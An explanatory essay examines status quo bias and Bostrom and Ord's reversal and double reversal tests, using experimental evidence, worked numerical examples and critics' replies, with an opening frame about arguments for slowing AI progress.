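# The reversal test and the argument that slower AI progress keeps options open

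## What are status quo bias and the argument from keeping options open?

The argument from keeping options open is a reason for wanting artificial intelligence (AI) to advance slowly, or at any rate no faster than it does today. It does not depend on forecasting any particular disaster. In outline it runs:

1. Large changes in AI may be irreversible, meaning impossible to undo, or too costly to undo within the period that matters.
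2. People will know more later than they do now about what AI does and how to manage it.
3. When a step may be irreversible and better information is on the way, it is wise to keep the choice open until the information arrives.
4. Slow or unchanged progress keeps the choice open, while faster progress may close it.
5. So AI progress should stay slow or unchanged.

"Unchanged" here refers to the pace of AI progress, meaning how fast the capability of the best systems rises. At a constant pace, the systems still get better every year. People may find the argument convincing simply because they favour whatever pace they are used to. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised a check for this bias, called the reversal test.

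Waiting appeals most to people who admit they don't know how things will turn out. Bostrom and Ord argue that nobody can predict the long-term social, cultural and political effects of genetically enhancing human intelligence, and that even a complete list of the effects might not settle whether they were good on balance. They add that every important decision, including marriage and social reform, involves both kinds of uncertainty, so people have to fall back on intuitive judgement. Decisions about AI fit this description well. People who favour waiting seem not to need to predict the future or rank the possible outcomes. They need only believe that later decision-makers will be better informed. But when people rely so heavily on intuition, a bias can influence their judgement without their noticing, and a bias towards the present state of affairs would produce this preference for waiting.

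Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. Preferring the status quo is often sensible, however. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which first demonstrated the bias in controlled experiments, lists several good reasons for doing so. Switching may cost more than the better alternative is worth, especially if it requires an investment that nobody can recover. Learning about the alternatives takes time and money. Someone who analysed a decision carefully once may reasonably trust the result. Keeping options open is also a good reason, if waiting really does keep them open. A person with a sound reason of this kind is not biased, however strongly they prefer the status quo.

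Status quo bias differs from omission bias, which is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less bad than equal or smaller harm from action. The two often lead to the same choice, because leaving things as they are usually means doing nothing, but they favor different choices when somebody has to act to stop a change. Option value is the extra worth of keeping a choice open so that one can make it later with better information.

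### The experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question put the student in the position of someone who has just inherited a large sum from a great-uncle and must choose among four investments. In other versions the great-uncle had left a portfolio with a significant part already in one of the four, and the text stated that taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. A student who cares only about risk and return should answer the same way in every version. The share choosing each investment shifted all the same:

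| Investment | Already in the portfolio | Neutral version | A different one already in the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Each investment was most popular when it was the status quo. But the groups were small, with only 18 to 45 students seeing each investment in that position. The gap between the first and last columns was clearly larger than chance would produce only for municipal bonds.

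The effect is clearer when all the questions are combined into one estimate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that an option with a share N in the neutral version attracts about 0.177 + 0.83N when it is the status quo and about 0.83N when another option is. Less popular options therefore gain more from being the status quo. If four options each attract 25% in the neutral version, making one of them the status quo raises its share to 38.5% and lowers each of the others to 20.5%.

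Another of their questions is closer to the dispute about AI because the students had to set a quantity. Each student played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They all read the same information, except for the amount the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. Students who read that this was 100,000 acre-feet gave the town 153,000 on average, those who read 200,000 gave 183,000, and those who read 300,000 gave 200,000. Raising the earlier figure by 200,000 therefore raised the average answer by roughly 50,000. Part of that shift may be reasonable, since a predecessor's figure is some evidence of what is workable.

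Real choices are better evidence than students' answers to hypothetical questions, because students lose nothing by answering carelessly. Samuelson and Zeckhauser looked at the health plans of Harvard employees and compared people who had enrolled before 1980 with people who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Depending on age, between 27% and 50% of the long-standing members were in the old Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 6% to 25% of newcomers in the same age groups. Except in the year when a cheaper version of the old plan appeared, fewer than 4% of employees changed plans. Some of this loyalty is surely sensible, because the old plan let members choose their own doctor, and someone who has been a patient for ten years has a reason to stay that a new employee lacks.

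Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, studied how households value a reliable electricity supply. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe the survey, which covered two groups of Californian customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers were told that their answers would help determine company policy, and they ranked six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was labelled as the status quo. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% put their own service first, and only 5.7% preferred the less reliable service with a 30% cut in rates. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% put their own service first, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service with a 30% increase in rates.

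Either result alone would be unremarkable, but together they are hard to reconcile with a stable view of what reliability is worth, since the groups differed little in income or electricity use. Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them, which could explain the results without status quo bias.

People tend to keep what they are given even when they have owned it for only a few minutes, which habit cannot explain. *The Endowment Effect* (Marzilli Ericson and Fuster, 2013) describes an experiment, published by Knetsch in 1989, in which some participants received a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, and all of them could then swap. Among those given a mug, 89% kept it, as did 90% of those given chocolate. In a third group, which started with neither, 56% chose the mug and 44% the chocolate. Because the items were assigned at random,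 about half of the owners should have wanted to trade, but only about one in ten did. People seem to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect.

### What has replicated

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions in a preregistered online study with 311 and then 316 American participants. The bias was strongest in a question about dividing a road-safety budget between cars and highways. The odds of choosing a given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current one as when it was an alternative to the current one. A question about academic jobs also showed the bias. The portfolio question showed the expected pattern more weakly, and the differences for the two company investments were not statistically significant. A question about the colour of a new car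 gave little or no support, although the 1988 experiment had found an effect for every colour. They also calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They accept that the bias exists but advise caution about calling it pervasive.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that choosing a car colour differs from setting a public budget. Changing a colour is free, the outcome is certain, and most people know which colours they like. With a public budget, people can imagine drawbacks that are not stated in the question, and they may assume that others have already examined the present arrangement. Xiao and colleagues could not test these ideas with their data. If these ideas are right, we should expect people to strongly favour the status quo on a public and uncertain matter such as the speed of AI, partly because they reasonably guess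 that change has hidden drawbacks.

Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, used a chatbot to ask 756 people the budget, portfolio and job questions. When the conversation beforehand was simple, the results for two of the three questions were consistent with earlier studies. Marzilli Ericson and Fuster report many successful replications of the standard endowment effect designs, but also laboratory procedures under which the effect disappears and mixed results outside the laboratory.

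### Loss aversion, and why keeping a mug is no mistake

The best-known explanation for these findings is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. Nearly every change brings both losses and gains, so someone who takes the present as the reference point and counts losses double will turn down many changes whose gains exceed their losses.

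Marzilli Ericson and Fuster give a simple model of the mug experiment. Let *m* be what the mug is worth to its owner and *c* what the chocolate is worth. Let λ be the number of times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain, and let η be the weight of such gains and losses relative to the ordinary enjoyment of the goods. The owner of the mug trades only if

*c* ≥ *m* × (1 + ηλ) / (1 + η).

With λ = 2 and η = 1, for instance, a person who starts with either the mug or the chocolate will trade it only if the other is worth at least one and a half times as much to them. Someone who values the two about equally will therefore keep whichever they started with.

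The reference point can move without any change in the facts. Bostrom and Ord cite an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% took the certain option. When the same certain option was worded as "400 people will die", only 22% took it. FORRT's online atlas of replication studies lists four replications of Tversky and Kahneman's paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, and all four succeeded.

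It is less clear what sets the reference point in ordinary life. Marzilli Ericson and Fuster suggest that expectations may matter as well as ownership. If so, people might measure losses in AI against the progress they expect rather than against today's systems. The evidence for this is thin. FORRT lists one replication of *Expectations as Endowments*, an experiment the two economists published in 2011, and it failed.

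Status quo bias is much better established than any explanation of it, and it is not certain that loss aversion is the cause. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias even in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, such as the one about the road-safety budget, and concluded that loss aversion could not be the only source. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites work by Chapman and colleagues, who found in large representative samples that people with a strong endowment effect were no more loss-averse about risks than anyone else. According to the essay *On Hreha on Behavioral Economics*, some critics accept that people often behave as if they were loss-averse but attribute this behaviour to status quo bias and the endowment effect, rather than the other way round.

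Whatever the cause, a person who keeps a mug may not be making a mistake. Bostrom and Ord point out that people may grow fond of what they receive, and that acting on a fondness is not irrational, even if there is no reason for the fondness. But in an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, students who had received a pen were more than twice as likely as others to choose a pen over two chocolate bars (56% against 24%), yet they did not rate pens as more attractive. They seem to have disliked giving the pen up more than they enjoyed having it. Avoiding that displeasure is also a good reason to keep a pen.

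Bostrom and Ord think fondness is a less likely explanation for the portfolios and the electricity survey, and they rule it out as a defence of ethical judgements. Whether faster AI progress would be good or bad for the world depends on its consequences. People's distress at rapid change counts among these, but a judge's own comfort with the present pace does not make that pace better. Bostrom and Ord admit that bias is hard to prove and that each of these experiments has other possible explanations. They treat the evidence as grounds for suspecting bias, and use the reversal test to investigate that suspicion in a particular case.

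## How does the reversal test work?

Bostrom and Ord use human intelligence as their example. They suppose that scientists have found a medically safe and affordable way to raise it, and they ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good on balance. Many people expect the consequences to be bad. Cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Parents might become less accepting of their children, and the enhanced might oppress everyone else. Some critics also doubt that the benefits would be large. The bioethicist Søren Holm argued that extra intelligence improves a person's social standing only while most other people lack it.

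Supporters of enhancement find such views puzzling, since nearly everyone approves of education, which also improves people's thinking. They may suspect their opponents of a bias against new things, and the opponents can accuse them of the opposite bias. To get past this exchange, Bostrom and Ord ask the opponents a question that sounds perverse: would it be good to lower intelligence by an equally safe method?

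Hardly anyone thinks that lowering intelligence would be good. But a person who thinks that raising and lowering it would both be bad is committed, perhaps without noticing, to the claim that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. This is a surprising claim, and most people who object to enhancement have never argued for it.

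The general procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the parameter, which is the quantity that somebody proposes to change, and the direction of the change.
2. Decide whether the change would have bad consequences overall. If it would not, the test goes no further.
3. Consider a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction.
4. If that would also be bad, those who hold both views must "explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter".
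5. If they cannot explain it, there is reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a speed limit. Suppose most people oppose both raising the limit from 60 to 70 miles per hour and cutting it to 50. People normally expect whoever proposes a change to justify it. Under the reversal test, the proposer still has to give some reason, but those who oppose both changes then have to explain why 60 is the right limit. They may well be able to, if engineers picked 60 after studying accidents.

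Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, apply the same reasoning to serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan had objected to using drugs to improve people's moral behaviour. They pointed to an experiment in which people who took citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several others. Harris and Chan considered this an impairment of moral judgement. Kahane and Savulescu reply that if more serotonin makes moral judgement worse, the natural conclusion is that people should have less of it, and researchers already know how to lower it. Everybody has some level of serotonin, and that level is either too low, too high or optimal, so anyone who opposes both raising and lowering it has to argue that it is optimal.

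### Why few values are local optima

On a graph with the parameter along the bottom and the goodness of the consequences as the height of the line, the local optima are the peaks. From nearly every other point, the line goes up in one direction or the other. If the parameter can take a wide range of values and only a few of them are peaks, the actual value would be at a peak only by coincidence, unless something had put it there. This is why Bostrom and Ord place the burden of proof on anyone who opposes both raising and lowering the parameter.

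A local optimum need not be the best value of all, just as the top of a small hill need not be the highest point in the district. Someone who admits that the present value is not ideal may therefore still have to defend it as a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord discuss the example of *Beyond Therapy*, a report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics raised many worries about extending healthy life and then asked whether people already live too long. The council answered that it did not regard the present average lifespan as ideal but would not favour going back to shorter lives either, and then moved on. Bostrom and Ord think that if the council believed both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it owed its readers an argument for that belief at that point.

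Local optima can be rare. Suppose a parameter runs from 0 to 100, the best value is 50, and things get steadily worse the further the parameter is from 50. If it is now at 58, raising it by 2 makes things worse, but lowering it by 2 makes them better. A change of 2 makes things worse in both directions only if the parameter is already between 49 and 51.

A step up of any size *s* makes things worse from every position above 50 − *s*/2, because it ends further from 50 than it began. A step down of the same size makes things worse from every position below 50 + *s*/2. Steps in both directions make things worse only from positions between those two, an interval of width *s*.

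| Size of the step | Positions from which both directions are worse | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 to 51 | 2% |
| 10 | 45 to 55 | 10% |
| 40 | 30 to 70 | 40% |

(The last row assumes that things go on getting worse beyond the ends of the scale.)

With a step of 40, a person can reject both directions without believing that the present value is a peak. From 58, the step leads to 98 or 18, both worse than 58, although 56 would be better. The person only has to believe that the peak is less than 20 away. Bostrom and Ord make the same point in a footnote, where they say the test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Someone who opposes turning people into a superintelligent species therefore has less to explain than someone who opposes a few extra IQ points. Kahane and Savulescu complain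 that the debate about enhancement concentrates on superhuman transformations, when the methods likely to arrive soon would work within the normal human range. The test is strongest for those smaller changes.

The percentages depend on the shape of the curve. Five peaks of the same kind would raise the share for a step of 2 from 2% to 10%. The percentages also depend on the assumption that the parameter could just as easily have been anywhere on the scale, which is false if some process has pushed it towards a peak. One of the four answers Bostrom and Ord consider on their opponents' behalf is that evolution is such a process. Kahane and Savulescu accept that evolution may have brought the size of the human heart to a local optimum, but they argue that blind processes seldom produce the level that is best by people's own values, since evolution selects only for reproductive success. They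 also point out that people differ, so even if there were one best level of serotonin, a great many people would be far from it.

### How strongly the test suggests bias

Unbiased people also sometimes reject both directions, because they make mistakes or because the present value really is a local optimum. Rejecting both is therefore evidence of bias only if biased people do it more often, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this exact.

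In an example with invented numbers, 100 out of 200 people have status quo bias on the question at hand. Biased people reject both directions 80% of the time and unbiased people 10% of the time, so 80 biased people and 10 unbiased people reject both. Learning that someone rejects both directions therefore raises the probability that they are biased from 50% to about 89% (80 of 90).

Now suppose there is good reason to expect a local optimum, as with the size of the heart. Unbiased people will know this, and perhaps 70% of them will reject a change in either direction. The group that rejects both changes now contains 80 biased people and 70 unbiased ones, so rejecting both raises the probability of bias only from 50% to about 53%. The answers are the same as in the first case, but here they are almost no evidence of bias. A good explanation at the fourth step removes the suspicion of bias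 by showing that an unbiased person would have answered the same way.

The size of the step matters for the same reason. With the step of 40 in the earlier example, even an unbiased person who never made a mistake would reject both directions 40% of the time. Rejecting both would then raise the probability of bias from 50% to 67%.

The result also depends on how common the bias was to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 people are biased, 16 of them will reject both directions, along with 18 of the 180 unbiased people (again at 10%). The probability that someone who rejects both is biased is then about 47%, up from 10% but still slightly less than even. The psychological experiments are therefore essential to the case, but they don't justify the same starting figure for every subject. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found a much clearer bias for a public budget than for the colour of a car.

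Bostrom and Ord draw a stronger inference. They write that the test's function is to remove status quo bias, so if people's considered judgements change after they take it, their earlier judgements must have been biased. This doesn't follow, because people might also change their minds if they could not think of a reply on the spot, or if the argument was clever. Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, suggest testing by experiment whether people come to a different conclusion about enhancement once they have thought through the test, but their article is theoretical and reports no such experiment. The experiment would need a comparison group that heard an equally persuasive argument of some other kind.

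### The double reversal test

A person can sometimes answer the simple test without claiming that the present value is a local optimum, for example by saying that the change would cost too much or be too risky. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test partly to deal with such replies, and they introduce it with a story.

A poisonous chemical gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. The chemical will cause mild brain damage that lowers everyone's intelligence. Scientists have developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the poison. Almost everyone would agree that people should take the therapy.

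Many years later the poison is about to disappear from the water. People's brains will slowly recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord expect everyone to find it absurd to prevent this by pouring more poison into the water.

Suppose average intelligence starts at 100, the poison lowers it by 5 points, and the therapy raises it by 5.

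| | Average intelligence if people intervene | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| The poison arrives | 100 (they take the therapy) | 95 |
| The poison disappears | 100 (they put poison back) | 105 |

"Status quo" can mean either the present value of the parameter, which is 100 throughout, or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In ordinary cases these are the same, since a thing that nobody interferes with usually stays as it is, so it is hard to tell which one a person is attached to. In the story they differ. Keeping the present value would require intervening both times, which includes poisoning the water, while someone who cared about not intervening would do nothing both times and would have to let the first poisoning damage people's brains.

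Most people intervene the first time and not the second. Neither kind of attachment to the status quo explains both choices, but a belief that more intelligence is better does, because each choice leads to the higher average. The therapy would also have produced the final average of 105 if the water had never been poisoned, so if that result is good in the story, it should be good without the poisoning too.

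In its general form, the double reversal test starts with someone who thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both be bad. Suppose a natural factor threatens to move the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to offset this with an intervention? If so, suppose the natural factor is later about to vanish. Would it be good to undo the intervention? Someone who answers yes and then no has given what Bostrom and Ord call a strong prima facie case for making the intervention even if the natural factor had never appeared. A prima facie case stands unless somebody finds a good reason against it.

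This goes further than the simple test, which only casts doubt on a judgement. Bostrom and Ord think the stronger conclusion is justified because a person who would let intelligence rise at the end of the story has, in effect, already allowed for the costs and risks of a more intelligent population. For example, schools would have to adapt to cleverer children whether the rise came from a therapy or from cleaner water.

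The story still differs from a simple decision to enhance people. Adding poison to water is a harmful act, whereas letting people recover is not an act at all, and someone might recoil from the poisoning for that reason alone. Bostrom and Ord accept that the distinction between acting and allowing may matter morally, but they say it doesn't change the consequences, which are all they are asking about. By the end of the story, people have also had years to get used to the therapy. Bostrom and Ord think any effect of this would be far too small to justify opposing enhancement.

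A critic might also object that enhancing people directly would set a precedent for further enhancement, while treating victims of poisoning would not. Bostrom and Ord answer by repeating the story with a series of poisons. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the poison, and the poison eventually goes away, so intelligence ends up far above where it started. They challenge the critic to say when people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

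The double reversal test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord imagine a proposal to make everybody four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and there is no obvious benefit in everyone being taller. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be worth giving them growth hormone, and if the threat went away, it would make sense to stop. Here people would intervene to keep the present value and then reverse the intervention, and they could give a sensible reason for doing both. (The example is deliberately unrealistic. People have in fact been getting taller because they eat better, and Bostrom and Ord consider that a good thing.)

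A different check against status quo bias is also called a reversal test. It involves swapping the present state and the proposed change, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Someone wondering whether to move to a new city imagines already living there and asks whether they would move back. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug themselves into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and others have since asked whether people already plugged in would choose to leave. This check works for a choice between any two states, while Bostrom and Ord's test needs a parameter that can go up or down.

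### What follows from passing or failing

Someone who fails the simple test can find an explanation after all, accept that raising the parameter would be good, or accept that lowering it would be good. The test gives no reason to prefer raising over lowering. People are so sure that lowering intelligence would be bad that they will normally give up the judgement that raising it would be bad. With the speed limit, they might give up either judgement.

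Caviola and colleagues stress that bias alone cannot undermine the soundness of any objection to enhancement. A biased person may hold a correct view for bad reasons, and somebody else may later find good reasons for it. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the usual objections to enhancing intelligence are extremely implausible, but only after examining the best answers they can think of and rejecting each one.

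The easiest way to pass the reversal test is to want a change in the opposite direction. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, attacked genetic enhancement in The Atlantic Monthly (2004). He argued that parents should be open to what they have not chosen in their children, and that designing a child expresses a desire for mastery that spoils the relationship. An opponent might ask whether it would be better if parents had less control over their children than they have now, and Sandel's answer is largely yes. He believes parents have a duty to help children develop their talents, but thinks many already go much too far, pushing their children to become sports champions and managing their school careers. He sees the resemblance between this behaviour and genetic enhancement as a reason to distrust both.

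Bostrom and Ord therefore say that Sandel's view may pass the test. Passing would clear him of the suspicion of status quo bias, but it would not show that he is right about enhancement. It also depends on treating parental control as the parameter. If the parameter were children's average intelligence, he could not give the same answer, because he objects to parents' ambition rather than to children being clever.

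Supporters of enhancement pass even more easily, because they want to raise intelligence. They would pass even if their only motive were a love of novelty, because the test can detect a bias toward the status quo but not the bias toward change that their critics suspect them of.

Bostrom and Ord point out a complication involving inequality. Suppose only the wealthy could afford enhancement, and someone objects that this would increase inequality. We can ask them whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, which would reduce inequality. If they say no, they need to explain why. But the question is less effective when it concerns people of average means. Making such a person either better or worse off than average would increase inequality, so their present position is a local optimum as far as equality is concerned.

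Bostrom and Ord suspect that the test has less effect on opinions about economic policy than on opinions about altering human beings. They tentatively suggest that people have more practice thinking about economic change and are therefore less biased about it to begin with.

The reversal test applies to claims about consequences. Some people oppose altering the genes of future children because they believe it wrongs those children, whatever good it does, and Bostrom and Ord say their method cannot fully address such objections. It can still be used on any claims about consequences that those objections contain. For instance, if the worry is that parents would have too much influence over the next generation, one can ask whether it would be better for them to have less than they have today.

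Bostrom gave a further reason for caution in a 2011 interview on the Oxford podcast Bioethics Bites. He said he would be much more confident in these arguments if he knew why people have status quo bias. He suggested that people who let others take things from them may have looked foolish in the evolutionary past, so humans came to hate giving up what they had, but he was not sure that this was true or the full explanation. The reason for the bias matters for the test. If people evolved to cling to their possessions for the sake of reputation, that instinct is a poor guide to whether a society should raise its intelligence. But if they favour existing arrangements because these have usually worked, their preference may contain some information, even when they cannot explain it.

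## What counts as a good answer to the test, and what is wrong with it?

Bostrom and Ord consider four answers that opponents of enhancing intelligence could give to the test. They are based on evolution, transition costs, risk, and the view that an act is good only if it benefits particular people. Bostrom and Ord think such answers can succeed for some parameters, but that none succeeds for intelligence.

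### Evolution

The size of the human heart relative to the body is probably close to a local optimum. People whose hearts were much too large or too small would have left fewer descendants, so anyone who claims that the average heart is the wrong size has to say why. Bostrom and Ord think this reasoning holds under four conditions. The trait must play the same role today as in the Pleistocene, the ice-age period when modern humans evolved. Its costs and benefits must balance as they did then. Evolution must have had enough time to find the best value. And the trait must affect people's well-being in the same way as it affected their success in having children.

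Intelligence does not meet these conditions. Life on the savanna did not require reading, arithmetic or long concentration on abstract material. A large brain uses a lot of energy, which mattered when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head until caesarean sections became available. Some useful traits depend on many genes and are harmful until all of those genes are present, so they may never have evolved. Evolution also does not select for happiness as such. A capacity for cruelty may have helped people reproduce, though it is disastrous for human welfare.

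Most of these points show only that the present level of intelligence is not especially likely to be the best one. The point about energy also suggests a direction. Suppose that each extra unit of brain adds a constant benefit *b* to fitness, while the energy it needs reduces fitness by *cx*, where *x* is the brain's current size. Growth increases fitness until *cx* = *b*, so the optimum is *x* = *b*/*c*. If plentiful food halves *c*, the optimum doubles. The real relationship is more complicated, but when a drawback that limited a trait disappears, the trait's best value tends to rise. A change in the environment can also lower it. A sweet tooth helped people survive when calories were scarce, but in rich countries it now contributes to obesity and diabetes.

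### Transition costs and person-affecting ethics

Few people doubt that the metric system is better than US customary units, but Bostrom and Ord accept that the transition costs of switching could exceed the benefit. Raising everyone's intelligence would have transition costs too. Schools might need new curricula, some games would become too easy, and parents might struggle with children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord reply that these costs would occur only once, while the benefits would be permanent. Schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons, and plenty of clever children grow up with less clever parents.

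A one-time cost and a permanent benefit don't by themselves justify a switch, because the benefits of the metric system would be permanent too. If people discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, a permanent benefit of *b* a year is worth *b*/*r* today, which at 4% is 25 years' worth of benefits. A switch is worthwhile only if it costs less than this. Bostrom and Ord are in effect guessing that the benefits of higher intelligence would exceed the transition costs much sooner than the benefits of new units would. The guess is plausible, but they admit that nobody can add up all the costs and that status quo bias can distort intuitions about the total. This is one reason they turn to the double reversal test, which already allows for such costs.

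Apart from risk, the remaining answer comes from person-affecting ethics. On this view, people ought to benefit those who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides, but they have no general reason to create more happy people. Choosing an embryo with better prospects therefore benefits no child, because it brings a different child into existence instead of improving the same child's life.

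Bostrom and Ord point out that hardly anyone would approve of deliberately selecting embryos with severe cognitive disabilities. They ask why the reasons against doing so would not also favour selecting for higher intelligence. Existing people might want more intelligent children, or benefit in old age from the medical discoveries of a cleverer generation. A defender of person-affecting ethics could answer that it is wrong to create a miserable life, although nobody has a duty to create a happy one. But then the important boundary is between lives that are worth living and lives that are not, which has nothing to do with the present average intelligence.

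The answer is weaker still when the people to be enhanced are already alive. Nobody would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so anyone who would also refuse to become slightly more intelligent has to explain why their present level is best for them. Person-affecting ethics is a stronger objection to radical enhancement, which might replace someone with a different person. But Bostrom and Ord note that children also change profoundly as their minds develop, and people do not think growing up is bad for them.

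### Risk, and attempts that backfire

A society may know that it is not at a local optimum and still have good reason to stay where it is. Suppose that raising a parameter slightly has a 90% chance of making things 5 units better and a 10% chance of making them 50 units worse. The expected change is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the society should not raise it. If lowering the parameter would certainly make things worse, the society should keep the current value, even though it thinks a slightly higher one would very probably be better.

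Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reasoning but argue that uncertainty also includes the chance of unexpectedly good results. If 2 of the 90 percentage points belong to an outcome that is 100 units better, the expected change becomes 4.4 + 2 − 5 = +1.4, and the society should go ahead. People may overlook such outcomes because disasters are easier to imagine. Bostrom and Ord picture a group of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. They could not have foreseen medicine, let alone music or poetry. Greater intelligence might also reduce risk, for instance by helping people stop pandemics or notice threats that nobody yet understands.

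Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, grants that a more intelligent Australopithecus would probably live longer, but sees no good reason to think it would be happier. The available evidence, he says, suggests that people in pre-industrial societies are at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

Clarke also distinguishes the side effects of an enhancement that works from the harm done when an attempt at enhancement backfires, two dangers that opponents of enhancement tend to treat as one. An attempt to raise intelligence might damage it, and an attempt to lower it might do far more damage than intended. If success would bring a gain of *g* and failure a loss of *l*, an attempt is worthwhile only when the probability of failure is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, that limit is 20%. If the probability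 is higher, nobody should try to raise the parameter, however sure they are that a higher value would be better.

Clarke therefore revises the burden of proof. In his version, people who oppose changing a parameter in either direction have to explain why attempts to change it are more likely to do harm than good, but they do not have to show that its present value is an optimum.

This is an improvement, and Bostrom and Ord's discussion supports it. They say that someone can defend customary units on grounds of cost without calling them optimal, yet the wording of their test requires an explanation of why changing the parameter cannot improve matters. Clarke's version should account for the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. In the example with a 10% chance of losing 50 units, the change is much more likely to help than to harm, but refusing it is still right.

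Bostrom and Ord rule out medical accidents by assuming that the method is safe. Clarke's answer is therefore weaker against their imaginary therapy than against real proposals, which are not guaranteed to be safe.

The double reversal test does not fully answer the worry about backfiring either, although Bostrom and Ord say that it takes account of risk. When people in the story decide whether to put the poison back, they have already used the gene therapy for years and know that it works. A society that was never poisoned would still have to take the risk of introducing the therapy. The people in the story took that risk to avoid losing 5 points of intelligence. They might reasonably refuse the same risk for a gain of 5 points, if they think that each further point is worth a little less than the one before.

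Clarke's final objection is that the test doesn't help when people disagree about enhancement because they disagree about whether interfering with complicated things usually ends badly. Those who think it does will reject a change in either direction, and the test cannot show whether their general view about risk is correct.

Taken strictly, this argument proves too much. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for disputes in which people's intuitions conflict. If a conflict about risk were enough to make the test useless, anyone could escape it by claiming to feel that the change is dangerous, even though that feeling may come from status quo bias.

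A weaker conclusion is reasonable: the test is less informative if some people sincerely distrust interference, but it is still informative. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 people are biased, and 80% of the biased people but only 10% of the others reject both directions. Now suppose that 40 of the unbiased people sincerely distrust interference and all reject both. With 6 of the other 60, that makes 46 unbiased people who reject both, compared with 80 biased people. The probability that someone who rejects both is biased falls from about 89% to 63%, which is still higher than the 50% for the whole group.

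Another check is whether a person applies their caution consistently. Bostrom and Ord mention that pregnant women take folic acid to protect their babies' development, and that schools and universities exist largely to improve people's thinking. Someone who objects to every new way of improving the mind but to none of the familiar ones probably has some reason other than a general distrust of interference.

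### Who has to give reasons?

Other critics reject the burden of proof itself. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann compared Bostrom and Ord's method to the tactics of creationists, who argue that creationism deserves equal standing because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because creationists avoid discussing overwhelming evidence for evolution, while there is no similar body of evidence for opposing enhancement that Bostrom and Ord could avoid. Nordmann also complained that Bostrom and Ord ignore approaches to ethics based on neither consequences nor duties. He and Christian Weidemann also objected to the double reversal test. As far as Clarke could tell in 2016, no philosopher had yet applied that version in a published work.

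*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), an essay in the journal Voices in Bioethics, defends status quo bias as inherited caution. It argues that people rarely understand all the effects of a change, so their ancestors usually did better by keeping to what had worked. Unease about a change may therefore be wise even if the person who feels it cannot explain it. The essay grants that such instincts may no longer suit the modern world, but its author does not find it obvious which side has the burden of proof.

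This is the argument from evolution again, applied to people's caution rather than their intelligence, and the same four conditions are relevant. Evolution could adjust people's caution only to the kinds of change their ancestors met. An instinct that kept them from eating unfamiliar plants is little help in judging gene therapy. Still, if people who feel uneasy about a change turn out to be right more often than chance, their unease is evidence, much like an experienced doctor's hunch. How often they are right is a factual question, and the essay gives no figures.

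The essay also warns against considering one parameter at a time, because the variables of nature and society depend on one another. A society tends to adapt to the current value of a parameter, as buildings and clothes fit people of the present height, and this can make an ordinary value a local optimum for a while. Local optima may therefore be more common than Bostrom and Ord's graph suggests. But society would have adapted to a different height in the same way, and would adapt again after a change, once builders had made new doorways, so in this case the apparent optimum reflects a transition cost.

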